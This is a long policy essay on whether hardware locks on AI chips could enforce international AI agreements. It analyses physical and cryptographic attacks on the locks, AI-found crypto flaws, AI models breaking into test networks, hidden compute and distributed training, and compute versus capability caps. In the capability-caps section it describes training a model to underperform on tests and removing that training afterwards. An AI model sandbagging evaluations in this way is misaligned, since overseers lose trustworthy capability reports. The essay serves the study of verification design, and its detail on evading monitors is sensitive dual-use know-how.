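Tamper-evident enclosures, which only have to show that someone opened them, could be enough for a verification-based agreement. States could borrow seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, but these have weaknesses too. Petrie and Aarne warn, citing tests by Roger Johnston and colleagues, that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They think it would still be difficult to break the seals on a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

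States could start sooner with confidential computing, a set of security features already built into many processors. These features isolate a program from the rest of the computer and let the processor sign a record of what it ran. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not claim in 2025 that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find serious flaws in these systems that attackers can exploit without touching the hardware. Petrie and Aarne conclude that confidential computing would probably not hold against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access, which a state would have in its own data centres.

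None of this evidence involves AI. Better AI might help the leader's engineers work out how to open an enclosure, but somebody would still have to open each one.

### Why the cost per chip matters

The total cost of freeing n chips is roughly

F + nc

where F is the one-time cost of discovering how to break the lock and c is the cost of applying the discovery to each chip. A physical attack has a high c because it takes skilled work and may trigger the mechanism that destroys the chip. If each attempt costs a, succeeds with probability s and otherwise destroys a chip worth v, the average cost per freed chip is

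c = (a + (1 − s)v) / s

The table uses invented figures of $5,000 for an attempt and $30,000 for a chip.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost per freed chip | Cost of freeing 100,000 chips | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $320,000 | $32 billion | 900,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $4 billion | 100,000 |
| 90% | $8,900 | $0.9 billion | 11,000 |

An enclosure that fails one time in ten could therefore still be a good lock. The leader would destroy nine chips for every one it unlocked, and other states might notice the losses. If AI helped the leader's engineers succeed 90 percent of the time, the enclosure would add less than a third to the price of a chip.

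The leader might not need to free many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in 56 days. A team that freed ten chips a day would have that many in about seven months, though it would need more than four years to match the 16,000 that Meta used. Larger enclosures would make this faster. If each held a rack of 72 chips, the leader would need to open only 29 to get 2,048 chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that large enclosures are probably faster to design and install, so states in a hurry might choose them anyway.

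If the leader finds a software flaw, the high cost of physically attacking each chip no longer protects the locks. Suppose the leader spends $100 million finding a flaw and $1 per chip applying it. Unlocking a million chips would then cost $101 million, compared with $8.9 billion for physical attacks that succeed 90 percent of the time.

A shared secret creates the same weakness. In one design that Petrie and Aarne discuss, opening the enclosure destroys a key that the chip needs to read its built-in software. But a state that obtained that software once could use it on all its chips, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A lock would be safer if nothing the leader learned from one chip worked on another.

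### Cryptography

Each government would sign a flexHEG's new rules with a private key, and the chip would check the signature with the matching public key. If the leader could forge the other governments' signatures, it could write new rules for every chip at once without opening any of them.

Growth in computing power alone shouldn't let the leader break the cryptographic locks it installed. Trying every value of an n-bit key takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the defender's. If the leader's computers became a million times more powerful, 20 more bits would make up for it. The greater danger is a mathematical discovery that lets an attacker skip most of the work.

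AI made such a discovery in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK, a signature scheme, as a standard that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halved its effective key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

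Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack needs only about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Without the attack, the same gain would have required 26 doublings in computing power. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that this was encouraging because the review process had worked. Lock-makers could be similarly reassured if AI found the flaws in their signature scheme before they installed it, but if the leader's AI found them afterwards, the leader might keep them secret.

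Mythos Preview had less success against AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. It made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still completely impractical and doesn't work on the full cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports broader results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes in its easier tier and six to twelve full-strength schemes in the next tier.

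On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

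These discoveries leave lock-makers with sound algorithms to choose from. A lock designed today could use the new standards, but one that relied on the affected algorithms would need urgent repair. Lock-makers could also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that the leader would have to break both schemes. If each scheme had an independent 10 percent chance of failing within a decade, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. An AI good at breaking many kinds of scheme would make the failures less likely to be independent.

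However, the way the companies handled their discoveries would worry a rival. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, which is understandable because publishing the details could help criminals. But if an American lock had depended on one of these algorithms, Washington could have learned of the flaw before Beijing, and Beijing could not have told from the announcement whether the lock was still safe.

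### Software and networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended one. By December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

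| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the help of a security company. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer.

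Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. They give less reason to doubt that a state could break its own lock, because it could switch off its AI's safeguards and would own the building, the computers and probably the security team.

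But company networks also differ from locks in that they contain many programs, accounts and settings, any of which may have a flaw, whereas a guarantee processor could run one small program. The results may therefore apply more to the systems around the lock than to the lock itself. Petrie and Aarne list theft of authorisation keys among the threats to a flexHEG, and a government that kept its signing key on an ordinary office network would be taking a large risk.

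Defenders may also find AI harder to use. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports this argument from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacking AI can easily tell whether its attack worked. A defending AI gets no such clear signal, and its mistakes can shut down the systems it protects, so a person has to approve each action. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems", which would be literally true of a lock that several governments controlled.

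When Martin wrote in September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. The Zero Energy results came later. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats AI progress as changing the risks for every organisation.

### Proving that a lock works

Some of Chismon's argument applies less to locks than to company networks. Lock-makers can do most of their work before anybody depends on the lock, and they can give their AI a clear signal of success by asking it for a proof.

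In formal verification, developers write a precise specification of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code meets it, with a computer checking every step of the proof. For a flexHEG, they might prove that the processor never accepts new rules without all the required signatures. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone thinks to try, a proof covers every possible input.

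The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to protect military vehicles from hacking. Professional attackers who already had access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break into the parts that flew it. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security software on Nvidia's chips also appears to have a formal proof.

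The seL4 proof took specialists years, so developers have rarely attempted anything similar for larger programs. AI could considerably reduce the work involved. It can already do research-level mathematics, and in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Some recent mathematical results include proofs that a machine can check, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

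Formal proofs would be especially useful between unequal states because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The leader's AI could write the proof, and the rival could check it with a small program of its own. The rival wouldn't have to trust the leader's AI or have an equally good one.

The rival would still have to check that the proof showed the right thing. Cryptography Engineering warns that such proofs are highly sensitive to how people state the theorem, and that checking the statement often takes human experts. A specification might require three signatures for new rules but omit any rule about resetting the chip's clock. Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as described, and a leader that got inside the enclosure could make that assumption false. Nor has anyone proved that forging a signature is hard. Practical signature schemes rely on problems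 that nobody is known to have solved quickly.

### Finding the flaws before the leader does

For parts of the lock without a proof, the makers would have to find the flaws before the leader could exploit them. Suppose the lock starts with k flaws. The makers find and repair each one with probability p, and the leader later finds each remaining flaw with probability q. Since the leader needs only one, its chance of breaking the lock is

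1 − (1 − (1 − p)q)ᵏ

The table assumes that the leader finds 90 percent of the flaws that remain.

| Flaws at the start | Makers find 90% | Makers find 99% | Makers find 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 60% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59% |

A simple lock with few flaws is therefore much easier to defend than a complicated one. This is an argument for a processor that enforces one narrow rule, such as a cap on computation, over one that tries to recognise every dangerous use of AI.

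Better AI could help the leader at first and the makers later. Suppose the lock starts with ten flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the leader has a 61 percent chance of breaking the lock. At 50 percent, the leader's chance rises to 94 percent, but at 99 percent it falls to about 10 percent, because the makers leave few flaws to find. These figures are correct only if the two searches are independent. If both sides used the same AI, the leader would probably miss the same flaws as the makers until it had a better model.

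AI companies have expressed a similar hope about software in general. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes a letter whose signatories expected more numerous and complicated attacks within months, but also thought defenders could use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years if they acted during what the letter called "the defenders' window". A lock's makers would have such a window before it was installed, if they had AI about as good as the leader's. The window would be less useful if the leader kept its best model to itself.

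### Codes that no computer can work out

Some cryptography stays secure however powerful the attacker's computers become. Suppose the other states generate a list of random 128-bit codes for each chip and store a copy in the chip. The chip runs for another three months only if it receives the next code on its list. The leader can't calculate that code from anything else, so it can only guess, and each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right.

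The lists would be easy to store. Ten years of three-month renewals would take 40 codes of 16 bytes each per chip, or 640 megabytes for a million chips. Each chip would have its own list, so reading one chip's codes would not help the leader unlock another. States could authenticate rule changes with related methods that are just as secure.

A lock of this kind would be safe from advances in mathematics, but the codes have to be inside the chip, where a leader that got through the enclosure could read them or disable the part that checks them. The other states would also have to protect their own copies from theft.

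### An installed lock stays the same

A company can usually patch a software flaw soon after a fix becomes available. The NCSC advises doing so within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But a flexHEG's rules and software might change only every three months, and its hardware would take years to replace.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding built-in flexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing a flawed version might take about as long. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the first success against a weakly defended network came only about seven months before repeated success against a hardened one. Even the shortest hardware transition would take at least six times as long.

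How long a lock lasts depends on how much stronger it is than it needs to be at the start. If breaking it initially costs C, that cost halves every h months, and the leader is willing to pay B, the lock holds for

h × log₂(C / B)

months. Suppose breaking the lock would cost $64 billion at first, the leader would pay $1 billion, and the cost halves every six months. The lock would hold for three years, less than the quickest hardware transition. Nobody knows the real halving time. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but two models attacking one network don't establish a trend.

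Cryptography lasts much longer under the same formula, because designers can easily add a lot of excess strength. A scheme with 128 bits more than it needs would last 64 years if the computation needed to break it halved every six months. A mathematical discovery could eliminate many of those years at once. The attack on the smallest version of HAWK removed 26 bits, equivalent to 13 years at this rate, in about 60 hours.

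These differences suggest that states could design a longer-lasting lock by making the cryptography far stronger than it needs to be, keeping the software small enough to prove correct, and planning to replace the enclosures. The enclosures would still be the part most likely to fail, but the leader would have to break into them one device at a time.

### Repairs that need the leader's consent

Under a ruleset-based agreement, a repair might need the leader's signature. A leader that had found a flaw could delay the repair without admitting what it knew, for example by saying that the new software needed more testing. That claim would be hard to dispute because a faulty update could disable thousands of expensive chips.

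The other states could press the leader by refusing to renew the flawed version, but this would work only if the leader was not yet ready to exploit the flaw. Otherwise, their refusal might prompt it to do so immediately.

A rival that found a flaw in the leader's lock would face a difficult choice about whether to report it, because asking for a repair might tell the leader how to get free. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people responsible for the system and give them time to repair it before publishing. Anthropic, for example, shared its attack on HAWK with the designers in June 2026 and published it in late July. Those designers had good reason to want flaws fixed, but a leader that wanted to escape its lock could try to exploit the flaw instead, and it would have physical control of the chips.

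States could agree in advance that tightening a lock requires fewer signatures than loosening it. A chip might accept a repair from a single government if a machine-checked proof showed that the new software permitted nothing the old software forbade. The leader could not then veto the repair. But a rival could use such repairs to block more and more of the leader's legitimate work, so the proof would also have to show that an agreed list of uses remained available. Fixing a hardware flaw would still require the leader to agree to install new chips.

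Because repairs may come late or not at all, states would want other ways to discover a break. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they note that insecure chips may need replacing. The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

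If each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it 1.6 percent of the time. If AI let the leader defeat the three technical layers, that chance would rise to 12.5 percent.

AI could also weaken the human layers. Petrie and Aarne think a state's secret effort to defeat a flexHEG might involve hundreds of specialists. If 300 people took part and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95 percent. If AI agents did most of the work and only ten people knew, that chance would be less than 10 percent.

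## Whether the leader could bypass a lock it cannot break

An unbreakable lock restricts only the chips that carry it, and only the work its rules cover. The leader could still do the forbidden work on other chips, or reach the same result by permitted means. The locked chips would continue to report full compliance, so other states would have to look for evidence elsewhere, and where they should look depends on how the leader bypasses the lock.

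### Undeclared data centres

Researchers often measure hidden computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres and, in its sample, found every site above 10 megawatts but none below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

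A state trying to hide could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Sales records put a rough ceiling on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

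Even the lower end of that range would be enough to exceed a typical cap on training. If each chip runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and 100,000 can do it in about two weeks.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle hide 100,000 H100s under the sea and train AI on them, but that technicians would struggle to carry out the constant repairs. A mine with its own power supply would be a more practical hiding place, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

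### Many small sites

The leader could also spread the work over hundreds of small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of a model, and the sites exchange updates only occasionally, so they can use ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines evasion of a proposed treaty that requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. It estimates that within two years an evader could perform 10²⁴ operations with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion.

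The largest of these runs would need 4,706 sites and would waste most of its computation. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the evader would have to overtrain a smaller one. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a normal data centre.

Electricity use could reveal the sites. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes use. Utilities already find loads of this size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company compared the electricity entering each neighbourhood with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

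A careful evader would put each site behind the meter of a large factory or office, where the extra load would be less obvious. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings at random. Parshall calculates that a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years would require about 800 visits a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 40,000 for 10²⁵. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so the first two figures are at least imaginable.

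Parshall estimates that an evader would need 131 to 298 sites with 16 H100s each for a run of 10²⁶ operations. This is far fewer than Rahman estimates, partly because Parshall assumes connections ten times as fast and uses a revised version of Rahman's simulator. If Rahman is right, inspectors would have a much easier job.

But Parshall considers a government searching its own territory with electricity records it trusts, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A leader hiding its own project could falsify the records or build a private power plant. Its rival would need independent meters and permission to inspect thousands of American or Chinese businesses. A two-year search could also be too slow, because the leader in Gan's model might need only a few months to gain a decisive lead. But finishing that quickly would require more sites, which would make the project easier to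 find.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, states could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade.

### Missing chips and old chips

Hidden sites need chips, and the leader might take them from its registered stock. If it had 5 million registered chips and reported 1 percent of them lost or broken each year, it could explain away 50,000 missing chips a year, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Inspectors could demand the remains of every broken chip and treat losses above a small quota as a violation. The quota would have to shrink as the leader learned to do more with fewer chips.

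Older chips have no lock. Rahman finds that the best choice for an evader is often Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. States could move old chips into monitored buildings and attach separate monitoring devices to them, but Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether such devices would work for every kind of chip. Unusual purchases of second-hand chips could reveal that a state was building a secret stock.

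If states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Any stock that stayed hidden would shrink as its chips wore out.

### New chips without locks

Making new chips in secret would be much harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging of AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory. A factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret today. Inspectors could watch the few existing plants and the sale of equipment to new ones, and as a last resort the parties could halt production.

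The suppliers are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so this dependence would restrain China more than the United States. These countries already restrict what they sell to China, while an American government that wanted unrestricted chips would need help only from friendly countries, which might find it hard to refuse.

Either country could try to build a complete domestic chip industry, and better AI might shorten the time needed. Other states would see the factories going up, but the leader could say it only wanted a secure supply of permitted chips. The rival would have to decide whether to object, years before the factories made any forbidden chips.

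### What a fixed cap allows over time

The leader may not need hidden chips if it can learn to do more with the computation it is allowed. Developers keep finding training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap of C operations is worth as much after t years as

C × gᵗ

operations were worth at signing.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 standard tests. Within families of models that shared training methods and differed mainly in computation, each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation raised capability by 0.168. Frontier models improved by 0.297 a year more than their extra computation could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each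 year a given capability needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before.

At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow after two years what required 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at signing. The table compares several rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of the cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
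| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 9 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |

The true rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, and their estimates ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year. A different way of choosing the leading models gave a central estimate of ninefold. Scher and Thiergart cite an earlier estimate of about threefold, and add that AI could speed up this kind of research because most of it is ordinary intellectual work.

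There are signs of such a speed-up. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so efficiency is not necessarily growing seven times as fast.

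Greater efficiency would also make hidden chips more useful. If a tenth of the leader's hidden chips broke down each year, 81 percent would be left after two years. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, the remaining chips would be 29 times as useful as the whole stock was at the start.

A cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. This claim comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no limit on its research.

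The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements. The opening post of backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, calls it "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then take about 10²⁶ operations today, which is right at the cap.

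### Caps that tighten

States could lower the cap as efficiency improved. A flexHEG that received new rules every three months would have to cut the cap by 36 percent each time to cancel out a sixfold yearly gain. The states should agree on the schedule at the start, so that the leader could not veto later reductions.

After two years the cap would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024, so the cap would block much ordinary commercial work. It would also be very hard to enforce, because about 110 H100s could reach the cap in a year and would need little more space than a shipping container.

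The states would also have to guess the rate of progress. If they planned for sixfold gains a year and the true rate was ninefold, the cap would allow 2.25 times as much effective computation after two years as they had intended. If the true rate was threefold, the cap would by then be a quarter of what it needed to be. The rules would have to count all the computation that went into a model. Otherwise the leader could stop at the cap, save the model and continue training it as a new run.

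Baker and colleagues doubt that states could enforce any fixed limit on computation or capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to develop defences against new capabilities before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Slowing the research could keep a fixed cap effective for much longer. Rahman assumes that efficiency would grow by only 50 percent a year under a strict international agreement. At that rate, the cap would take almost nine years to weaken as much as it would in two years if efficiency grew sixfold a year.

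Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable, for example by cutting it from 66 percent to 20 percent. They argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat, but only with stronger checks than their basic method. The audit would slow research on declared chips, but a state could still run experiments on hidden ones.

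### Caps on capability

A cap could instead apply to what a model can do, which would make the efficiency of its training irrelevant. But it is hard to find a measure of capability that the leader can't manipulate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for tracking progress because it is a single number that developers can measure before the later stages of training, which may bring their own dangers.

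Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in those later stages, when reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. The figures 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models illustrate the problem. Lower loss is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
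| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make the loss look worse on purpose without weakening the finished model, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could produce less trustworthy models.

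Kaplan prefers to add tests of the finished model. Companies would find it harder to cheat on these, because a product that scored badly would lose customers. But a government secretly developing AI for military use would have no customers to lose, so it could train a model to do badly on the tests and remove that training afterwards. Independent evaluators working inside the developer, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, might notice this if they could examine unreleased models. An average score could also hide a dangerous skill in one narrow field.

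### Inventions that no longer need the AI

Permitted AI could help the leader invent a weapon that works without AI. For example, anyone with a written description of Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK could use that attack without the model. The lock might then fail to protect the rival even if it is never broken.

States could try to broaden the lock's rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes, for instance by limiting their training on weapons data. They add that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military applications. Much useful research would also look harmless. A chip could hardly distinguish a calculation about a new material for an aircraft from one for a missile, and rules strict enough to block both would remove most of the benefit the leader hoped to keep by accepting a lock.

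Physical weapons would give the rival more warning than software. The leader would have to test the weapons, train people to use them and build factories. Satellites and spies could watch for all of this. A new way to break into computers might need only a few people and leave no trace until the leader used it.

Equal access to permitted AI could reduce the danger. Among the rules that states might verify, Baker and colleagues list a requirement that a country share its best models internationally. A rival with the same models could look for the same inventions and work on defences, although it might still lack the money or factories to use what it found. Sharing would also require the leader to give up much of its commercial advantage.

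### How other states could catch a bypass

Other states could look for hidden or forbidden work with Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep signed records of what each chip ran | Unsolved security problems; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Research still to do; the strongest versions need new hardware |
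| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; states must make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Little preparation needed, but staff may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Look for contradictions between the accounts of different staff | Little preparation needed, but staff may lie well |
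| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Available now, but hard for third parties to check |

States could fit some taps and sensors to existing chips, which would help with those made before the lock. The sensors might miss small violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats as an open question how closely power measurements can limit hidden work in a monitored data centre, and derives an upper bound on that work. Less precise measurements would let the leader hide more forbidden work beside its declared work.

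If the leader cheated, it would choose the route that inspectors monitored least well. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching forbidden work at declared sites but only a 40 percent chance of finding an undeclared one, the leader would build an undeclared site, and the better monitoring at declared sites would not stop it. Baker and colleagues therefore want each layer to cover false reports, undeclared work at known sites and hidden sites. Technical devices can confirm that registered chips are where they should be, but other states would depend mainly on people and satellites to find unregistered chips.

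The six layers are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A project with 110 H100s would fall outside that range, as would most research that turned discoveries made by permitted AI into weapons. The layers that rely on people might still uncover such work if enough people knew about it.

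## How states have treated commitments they outgrew

A leader that could break or bypass its lock might still keep it. No state has yet installed such a lock, so the closest evidence comes from alliances, arms treaties and constitutions whose makers later grew stronger or changed their minds.

### Alliances

States have signed hundreds of written alliances, and a war usually shows whether each partner kept its word. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) studied commitments made between 1816 and 1944 and found that states fulfilled about 75 percent of them. After signing, a change in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted that it would break its commitment. Major powers and nondemocratic states also broke their word more often, which Leeds attributes to their suffering less for it. An AI leader would be a major power whose strength had changed, so it would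 have at least two of these risk factors.

Leeds's study covers only what states did in wartime. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) also covers peacetime, following 304 two-member alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Members broke 105 of them and renegotiated 75. Another 47 ended after serving their purpose, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and the remaining 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new agreement with the same main obligations. For each year, Leeds and Savun compared the members with what they had been at signing, then estimated how changes affected the risk of each kind of ending.

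| Condition | Kind of ending | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Either member's share of world power has changed by more than 10% | Any early end | +88% |
| Either member's political institutions have changed | Any early end | +53% |
| The outside threat to either member has fallen by more than 30% | Any early end | +62% |
| The members are democracies | Violation | −55% |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | Violation | −59% |
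| The alliance also covers non-military cooperation | Violation | −62% |
| The alliance sets a term or conditions for ending it | Renegotiation | +168% |

If an alliance would otherwise have a chance S of surviving for some period, a change in power that is present throughout cuts that chance to

S^1.88

An alliance with a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years would then have a 27 percent chance. If political institutions had changed as well, the exponent would be 1.88 × 1.53, or about 2.88, and the chance would fall to 14 percent.

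These figures are weaker evidence about a rising leader than they seem, because Leeds and Savun count a loss of power the same as a gain, and a change in either partner is enough. They also put a state that grew by 11 percent in the same category as one that grew tenfold. The conclusion held for thresholds between 5 and 30 percent, but this doesn't show what a far larger shift would do. An early end also isn't necessarily a betrayal, since the partners may have agreed on new terms.

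The results on design are more useful for drafting an agreement about locks. Fixed terms appear to lead unhappy partners to renegotiate, as supporters of temporary locks would hope. Formal ratification made no difference to the risk of violation. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime broke more often, possibly because demanding provisions gave partners more to quarrel about. Syria and Libya planned complete military integration in 1980 and soon fell out over how to do it. But friendlier states may choose different terms, and Leeds and Savun could not separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the states' relationship.

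*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. It found that nondemocratic governments became more likely to abandon an alliance early when they came to depend on different groups in society, but the same change had no effect in democracies. This suggests that a rival would have less reason to worry about a type shift in Washington than about one in Beijing.

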